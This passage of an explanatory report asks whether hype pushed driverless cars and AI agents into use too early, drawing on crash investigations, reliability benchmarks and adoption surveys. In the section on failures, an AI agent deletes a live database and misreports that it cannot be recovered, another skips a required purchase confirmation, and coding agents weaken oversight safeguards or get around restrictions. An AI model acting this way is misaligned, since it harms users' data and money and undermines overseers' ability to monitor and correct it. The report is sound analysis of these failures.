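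A smart contract also follows fixed rules, so the same instruction in the same circumstances always produces the same result. Once developers understand a fault, they can often write a defence that works in other contracts too, as they did against flash loans. Fixes to a language model are less dependable, so AI developers can't count on eliminating a type of attack as completely.

On the other hand, an AI agent is usually easier to stop than a smart contract. A company can normally switch off an agent if it notices the problem in time, but many smart contracts have no pause button. Some crypto products can be paused. In September 2025 the lending system Venus detected suspicious activity 18 hours before an attack, then paused its operations and recovered the money within hours, according to The Block.

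## What did the driverless-car boom do to safety?

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for AI agents, because they are AI systems that act in public and can injure people who never agreed to take part. The boom had different results at three companies. Uber tested an unready car on public roads, and the car killed a pedestrian. Cruise expanded quickly and lost its California permit after a serious crash. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although California barred them from its freeways in November 2026.

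### What companies promised for 2020

Between 2015 and 2019, car and technology companies repeatedly set ambitious dates for driverless cars. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said fully autonomous cars were about two years away. Ford promised in August 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. A month later Lyft's co-founder predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. General Motors (GM), which had bought the startup Cruise in 2016, planned to launch robotaxis (driverless taxis) in big cities in 2019. In April 2019 Musk was still predicting a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020.

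All of these forecasts were wrong. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was also too optimistic. In March 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, but its whole fleet in November 2026 was 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles before a person had to intervene, yet Uber wanted to offer driverless rides by the end of that year. Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California in 2017, though the figures aren't directly comparable because companies chose which interventions to count and drove on different roads.

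Companies invested heavily in self-driving technology well before anyone was earning much from driverless rides. Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment between August 2014 and June 2017, though that total includes takeovers of companies that already had sales, such as Intel's purchase of Mobileye.

In May 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank promised Cruise $2.25 billion but held back $1.35 billion until the cars were ready for commercial use. That condition could have made Cruise more careful, because the cars had to be ready. It also gave Cruise a strong incentive to say they were ready, which could have made the company hastier.

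### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

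| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, which it soon predicted would continue along the next lane |
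| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

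Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

The NTSB data allow a rough estimate of this design's effect on the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 0.85 *g*, where 1 *g* is the acceleration of a falling object. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 *g*, but police found that the car could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road. Immediate full braking might therefore have barely stopped the car in time, ignoring the time brakes take to engage. Stopping from the point where the radar first detected Herzberg would have needed only gentle braking, at about 0.19 *g*.

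The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's own braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo got the two systems working together within nine months of the crash.

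That left the operator as the only safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. In tests at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for failing to supervise operators or guard against complacency, which is common when people monitor a machine that usually works.

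Uber put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut the crew to one. It told investigators that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Fortune (2019) notes that Cruise still used two. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and the head of operations was also the safety manager.

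The danger of relying on a bored human was already known. Google had tested a partly automated system with its employees in 2013 and filmed some of them napping or using their phones, so it abandoned the idea. Waymo's chief executive described the footage to reporters in October 2017, just as Uber was removing its second operator.

Five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller had also warned executives by email that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles, according to The Information. Five days is too short to show that executives ignored the warning, but the problems he described had built up over months.

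This is strong evidence of premature deployment even though Uber was testing the car and had stopped carrying passengers, because pedestrians faced the same danger either way. The decision to run more cars with fewer people also fits the claim that companies trade safety for speed, but the NTSB did not trace that decision to investors or hype.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise says this second collision was unavoidable. The company had programmed its cars to pull over after minor collisions to make crash scenes safer. The car's software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her beneath it and making her injuries worse.

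When Cruise recalled its cars that November, it estimated that a similar failure might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without anyone inside to take over, so more test driving probably would not have exposed the fault. Simulating a person trapped under the car might have.

Cruise staff met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next morning but, according to the DMV, didn't mention the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, citing both the danger and the missing information.

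Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm interviewed 88 people and found an "us-versus-them" attitude towards regulators (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It did not find that staff had deliberately deceived officials. Staff had planned to rely on a video to show officials the crash, but a poor internet connection disrupted the playback, and nobody described the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then.

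Quinn Emanuel was not a fully independent reviewer. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Cruise and its owner, GM, were both clients of the firm, and that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. The omission matters because GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and we can't learn from the review whether GM pressed Cruise to expand.

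Cruise expanded quickly. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and by the time of the crash it was operating or testing in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami. But there is no good way to tell whether its cars were less safe than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an institute funded by car insurers, counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but had no mileage figures to calculate a crash rate. Cruise is therefore a weaker example of premature deployment than Uber, though it better shows how concealment makes a failure worse.

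Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations into Cruise. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal safety regulators and paid a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash may not have been the only reason.

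### Waymo's safety record

Waymo moved more slowly. Google started the project in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and a limited one in Austin in 2024. It didn't offer the public driverless rides on freeways until late 2025.

Waymo also publishes its mileage and crashes. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. That comes to about 182 injury crashes, when human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance.

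Waymo built the human figure from police records and traffic counts for the counties where it operates, using only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then made two adjustments:

- It raised the number of human injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent never reach the police.
- It gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes.

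The first adjustment makes Waymo look only a little better. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, and those were also 82 percent lower.

The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars. Sober drivers in new cars would be harder to beat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. 271 million miles is also too few to say much about deaths, since American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles.

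IIHS checked Waymo's record for 2021 to 2024 by reading the individual crash reports and keeping only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Austin had a 4 percent increase based on few crashes. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, so the check was not entirely independent, but it used a different method and got a similar result for injuries.

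Some Waymo passengers might otherwise have taken the bus or walked, and Waymo's empty cars add traffic. But human drivers would have caused 182 injury crashes in only about 48 million miles, so Waymo has probably prevented injuries if its cars replaced at least 18 miles of human driving for every 100 miles they drove.

### Trouble on the freeways

All of this is weak evidence about safety on freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026. In May, its cars drove into freeway construction zones in California. The DMV restricted its freeway driving, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In a recall of this kind, the company usually updates the software and keeps the cars in service.

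The fix didn't last, and at least eight more cars drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but within days three cars entered lanes closed with cones.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) lists the DMV's reasons, including three cars in a construction closure near Burlingame and an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Despite the headline, the order covered only California. Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere, which affected five areas in all, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept operating on ordinary streets.

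On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the closed-lane fault had caused no known collisions or injuries, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

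Waymo's return to the freeways looks premature, even though nobody was hurt and its cars had an excellent record on other roads. By October the company knew that its cars sometimes drove into places where people were working on foot. In July, the head of an association of state highway safety offices had sensibly warned against overreacting to "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive, but this fault kept recurring after Waymo had tried to fix it.

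### Same boom, different results

The three companies differed in more than their results:

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly its parent company before the crash | GM, SoftBank and Honda | Google and its parent, Alphabet, until 2020 |
| Testing | Cut the crew so that it could run more cars | Entered several cities within about 16 months | Opened in four cities over four years, and added freeways later |
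| Backstops | One poorly supervised operator, with Volvo's braking off | Remote staff, and an automatic pull-over that caused harm | Remote staff, and trained specialists for freeway testing after the ban |
| Openness | Arizona collected no safety information from it | Did not tell the DMV about the dragging | Publishes crashes and mileage |

All three had ample funding and over-optimistic plans during the same boom. Hype alone therefore can't explain why Uber cut its crews while Waymo waited years to expand.

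The terms of the funding may explain more. Alphabet's advertising profits paid for Waymo, which didn't raise outside money until 2020, whereas part of Cruise's funding depended on its being ready to launch. Uber's team feared that the company's new chief executive would close the project, so it had reason to show quick progress.

Waymo's head start may also help explain its caution. Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015, six years after Google began, and a company that is behind has more reason to take risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. Three companies are too few to tell these explanations apart, and Waymo's behaviour on freeways suggests that its caution has limits now that it is growing quickly.

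The boom also paid for useful work, as the railway boom did. Without it, Waymo might not have had the money or the competition to get as far as it has. But Uber could have taken part in the boom and still kept two people in each car.

### Did one company's crash hurt the others?

The best-known evidence on public trust comes from surveys by AAA, the American motoring association. The share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, soon after the Uber crash in Tempe. That crash may not explain the whole rise, because a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in March 2018. The share had been higher, at 78 percent, at the start of 2017.

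The Cruise crash had no visible effect on fear of self-driving cars in AAA's surveys. The share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in early 2023, months before the crash, and was 66 percent in early 2024. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so its surveys can't show whether people trusted Waymo less because of Cruise.

Regulators mostly punished the company responsible. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death but let other companies continue. In late 2019, the NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no process for checking safety plans before tests began. Toyota and Nvidia voluntarily paused their own road tests. California gave Waymo its first permit to test without a driver in October 2018, seven months after the crash.

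In March 2024, about four months after suspending Cruise, California approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula despite objections from local officials. Approval might have come sooner without the Cruise crash, but any delay can't have been long.

A bill in Congress that would have let companies put many more driverless cars on the road failed in December 2018. Several senators had raised safety objections before the Tempe crash, so the crash may only have strengthened existing opposition.

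## Are AI agents being put to work before they are reliable?

Some are, mainly in jobs where nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect. But most companies don't yet rely on agents, and a person usually reviews the work of coding assistants, the most popular kind.

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash. Most companies that run AI agents publish nothing similar, so evidence about how reliable agents are comes from laboratory tests, a few companies' internal figures, surveys, and press reports of failures.

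### Running every task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench imitates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

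They tested the four parts of reliability as follows:

- **Consistency:** They ran every task five times under the same conditions and compared the results, the steps the agent took and the cost.
- **Robustness:** They reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail some of the time, and changed details such as date formats.
- **Predictability:** They asked the agent how confident it was after each task, then checked whether its confidence matched its results.
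- **Safety:** They had a language model read the record of each run, look for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check, and rate the possible harm.

Under the consistency formula, (2*p* − 1)², an agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of every task scores 0.36. Subtracting the score from 1 and halving the result gives the chance that two runs of the same task end differently, which is 32 percent for this agent.

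An early preprint would have given the same agent 0, because a mistake in the formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all have the same result. Articles that quote the preprint's consistency figures therefore make agents look less consistent than they were. The corrected score makes them look slightly more consistent than they were, because with only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average.

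Inconsistency is a bigger problem in long jobs. If an agent succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a ten-step job only about 35 percent of the time. To complete the job 90 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99 percent of the time. Real failures are often not independent, so the true figures may differ.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, has the corrected scores. Here are four of the 15 agents:

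| Tasks solved | Overall reliability | Consistent results | Copes with rewording | Confidence separates successes from failures | Follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The agent in the bottom row is fairly consistent because it nearly always fails. The one in the top row solved the most tasks of the 15 agents, and two of its runs at the same task would end differently on only about one task in 13. But its confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers a person should check. The fifth column gives the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

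Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Newer models clearly broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Newer models were also clearly better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed to be 80 percent confident, they were right closer to 80 percent of the time. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run.

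Whether the gain in reliability is "small" depends partly on how the researchers calculated the overall score, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. All 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. The least reliable agent fell 0.31 short of a perfect overall score, and the most reliable fell 0.13 short, less than half as much.

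The tests are also too small to find rare disasters. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent did something terrible once in a thousand runs, the test would have an 88 percent chance of missing it.

### Will better models be reliable anyway?

Equally capable models can differ in reliability, so developers may need to do more than make models more capable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a model's capability guarantees its consistency only when it always succeeds. Today's models are well short of that, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

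Their own data partly support the objection. The six agents that solved the most tasks also have the six highest overall reliability scores. The link is weaker among the other agents, where one that solved 28 percent of the tasks scored higher for reliability than one that solved 53 percent. Capability helps, but a buyer who looked only at success rates would not learn that the top agent's confidence scores are nearly useless.

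The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It has no results for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These may be more reliable, but that isn't a safe assumption, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 solved more tasks on GAIA than their predecessors without being any more reliable.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than the human.

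*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

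Estimates of horizons this long are rough. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the rapid growth is much better established than any single horizon.

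A 50 percent success rate is far too low for an agent that works without supervision. METR publishes time horizons for 50 and 80 percent success rates, but not for 99 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's method does allow a rough guess. It assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

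1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of that, or 5.4 hours. Then β is about 0.86, and the model would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes.

The one-fifth ratio is invented, and the formula is least trustworthy for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The eight-minute estimate could therefore easily be half an hour, or much less than eight minutes. Still, the same model can have a horizon of more than a day by one standard and of minutes by another, and the stricter standard is closer to what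 an unsupervised agent needs.

METR expects horizons at stricter success rates to grow about as fast as the horizons it measures. If they do, and a model is 99 percent reliable on eight-minute tasks today, then in about 11 months a successor would be as reliable on tasks of over an hour.

An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. A company that could identify the tasks the agent reliably completes could safely give it a lot of work, so it matters a great deal whether an agent's confidence predicts its success.

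### Agents at work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. The people METR times are new to the task, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers suggest that agents' success varies widely by task. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79 percent for watching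 training runs for problems, but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the longest real tasks that agents can complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. According to Naam, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

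Those multiples are fragile because some of the tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten can't be done by anybody, an agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than two in ten are impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent. OpenAI's plain success rates are better evidence, and they support the same general conclusion, that agents do much worse on real work than on METR's benchmark.

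Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The test is narrow because it covers one small organisation's work, but it shows that an employer can learn little from a benchmark score about which model to use.

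Agents are weakest at work whose quality is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated the best attempt at designing a test, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

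Training probably explains some of this unevenness. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which needs a quick way to tell success from failure. A program can check code or a proof in seconds, but nobody can check a choice of research project that way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

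### How many companies use agents?

These problems matter less where companies have not deployed agents, and fewer than one in five organisations in Gartner's 2026 survey had deployed any.

McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people in mid-2025 for *The State of AI in 2025*. Of these, 39 percent said their organisation was experimenting with agents, and 23 percent said it was expanding its use of them in at least one part of the business. No more than 10 percent said this of any one function, such as marketing or IT. "Expanding" can mean anything from a few teams to the whole company.

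In August 2025, newspapers widely reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's Project NANDA based largely on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. According to the report, 60 percent of organisations had looked into AI tools built for specific business tasks, 20 percent had reached a pilot, and 5 percent had put a tool into production. On those figures, most of the 95 percent without a tool in production had never run a pilot. Of the organisations that had, a quarter went on to use the tool, and some of the rest may still have been running their pilots.

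In June 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor risk control. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that most projects at the time were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did.

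The forecast still has a year to run. Gartner's later survey makes it look plausible, because so few organisations had deployed agents by 2026, but projects can be slow without being cancelled.

Cancelled pilots support the claim that hype attracts money, but they count against the claim that it leads to premature deployment, because a company that tries an agent, finds it unreliable and drops it has been careful. The surveys can't show how many of the companies that deployed agents were also careful.

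### Job cuts that companies reversed

Some companies replaced people with AI before they understood what those people did. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

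But Klarna kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff. Klarna seems to have cut too far in one part of its service, a smaller mistake than the headlines suggested. The only evidence for the assistant's output is Klarna's own figures, and the company had reason to make them impressive because it was preparing to go public.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an automated voice system that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs. It could have checked first by running the system alongside its existing staff for a few months and counting the calls.

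Both companies noticed the problem and could rehire. But dismissed workers bear much of the harm from such a mistake, and customers who got poor service may never be counted. Two well-known cases can't show how common reversals are, and companies that regret their cuts have little reason to announce it.

### Failures and the checks that were missing

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying the agent out. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Within days, Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, an inexpensive precaution that software companies had taken for decades.

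New York City launched its chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The following March, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. A lawyer could have found these errors in an afternoon by asking the chatbot common questions. The city relied on a disclaimer instead and kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams defended this, saying that the normal way to develop technology is to put it into use and fix the problems. But a business owner who follows illegal advice can end up in court, which makes this approach harder to justify than it would be for a restaurant finder.

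Two other failures were milder but had similar causes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow this. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the chatbot had no way to pass policy questions to a reliable source. A Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, only to find cheap eggs, but it skipped a required confirmation and spent $31 on a dozen.

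Microsoft's Bing Chat was a chatbot rather than an agent, but it is the clearest case of a product whose misbehaviour its maker could have known about in advance. After its launch in February 2023, it became hostile in long conversations, and it told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which it could have done from the start. The AI researcher Gary Marcus later drew attention to a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's own support forum, in which a user described similar behaviour during an earlier trial.

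More capable agents can also weaken the backstops, so a company can't rely on a safeguard that the agent can change. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction.

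These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since agents complete huge numbers of tasks without making the news. They are better evidence about causes. In most of them, the company could have prevented the harm with a cheap and familiar precaution, without making the model more reliable.

### Are companies too slow?

The adoption figures could be a sign that companies are missing out. An unreliable agent can still save a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to catch. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *r* hours. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task from scratch. On average, delegating takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*t* hours, so it saves time whenever

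*r* < *pt*

At OpenAI's 46 percent success rate, handing an agent a three-hour task saves time if checking the result takes less than 1 hour 23 minutes. The limit is 45 minutes at a 25 percent success rate and 2 hours 22 minutes at 79 percent. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth using, as long as the person checking its work catches the failures and they do no damage in the meantime.

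OpenAI's researchers seem to agree. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents. OpenAI sells these agents, and its researchers are unusually good at using them, so other companies will probably benefit less. But a firm that refused to use any agent until it succeeded 99 percent of the time would waste a lot of its employees' time.

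AI agents get the best results when a computer can check their work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Tests for the old version could show whether the new one behaved the same way, so *r* was small even though the task was large. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and would have an interest in a good story, but other programmers can run the finished program themselves.

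But tests miss some faults, and human reviewers can grow complacent, as Uber's operator in Tempe did. If an agent's success rate rises from 50 to 95 percent, its reviewer will see fewer mistakes and may stop looking carefully. The formula doesn't account for this loss of attention.

Holding agents back also has a risk, because employees may use AI without telling anyone. Project NANDA found that workers at more than 90 percent of the companies it surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40 percent of the companies had bought a subscription. Companies without a subscription whose workers use personal tools look slow in the adoption figures, but they have in practice already deployed AI, with no control over what data it receives or who checks its output.

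The charge that companies are too slow to adopt AI agents is strongest for work such as programming, where results are easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. It is weak for customer service, payments and legal advice, where an agent's answer often takes effect immediately and the customer has no easy way to check it. Many companies could be too slow with the first kind of work while others are too hasty with the second.

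### How much of this did hype cause?

The evidence of a race is strongest for Bing Chat. Microsoft launched it two months after ChatGPT came out, while Google was preparing a rival. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a race in search was starting that day, and later that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". A company in that position could lose a lot by delaying. But this doesn't prove that managers knew about the earlier complaint and launched it anyway, and Microsoft was rich enough to wait.

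The mistakes at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both look like ordinary cost-cutting. Companies have been cutting customer service costs for decades by moving call centres abroad or using automated phone menus, and Klarna's chief executive blamed the focus on cost. An exciting story about AI may also have appealed to Klarna's investors and managers. Hype could have made both companies overestimate what the software could do, but neither has published the estimates it used.

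New York presented its chatbot as part of a plan to make the city a leader in AI, so enthusiasm clearly played a part. But the city had no investors to please and no rival to beat to launch. Its refusal to take the chatbot down after the errors became public is easier to blame on a politician's reluctance to admit a mistake than on hype.

Replit's agent was one of many new products that promised to let anyone build software, and fierce competition may explain why it reached customers without such a basic protection. No public evidence shows that the company considered the protection and postponed it to launch sooner. The company may not have thought of it, because its earlier customers mostly wrote their own code and were less likely to delete a database by accident.

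The Air Canada customer used the airline's chatbot in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the boom that followed was not the reason the airline installed its chatbot.

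## How do the public and governments react when deployments fail?

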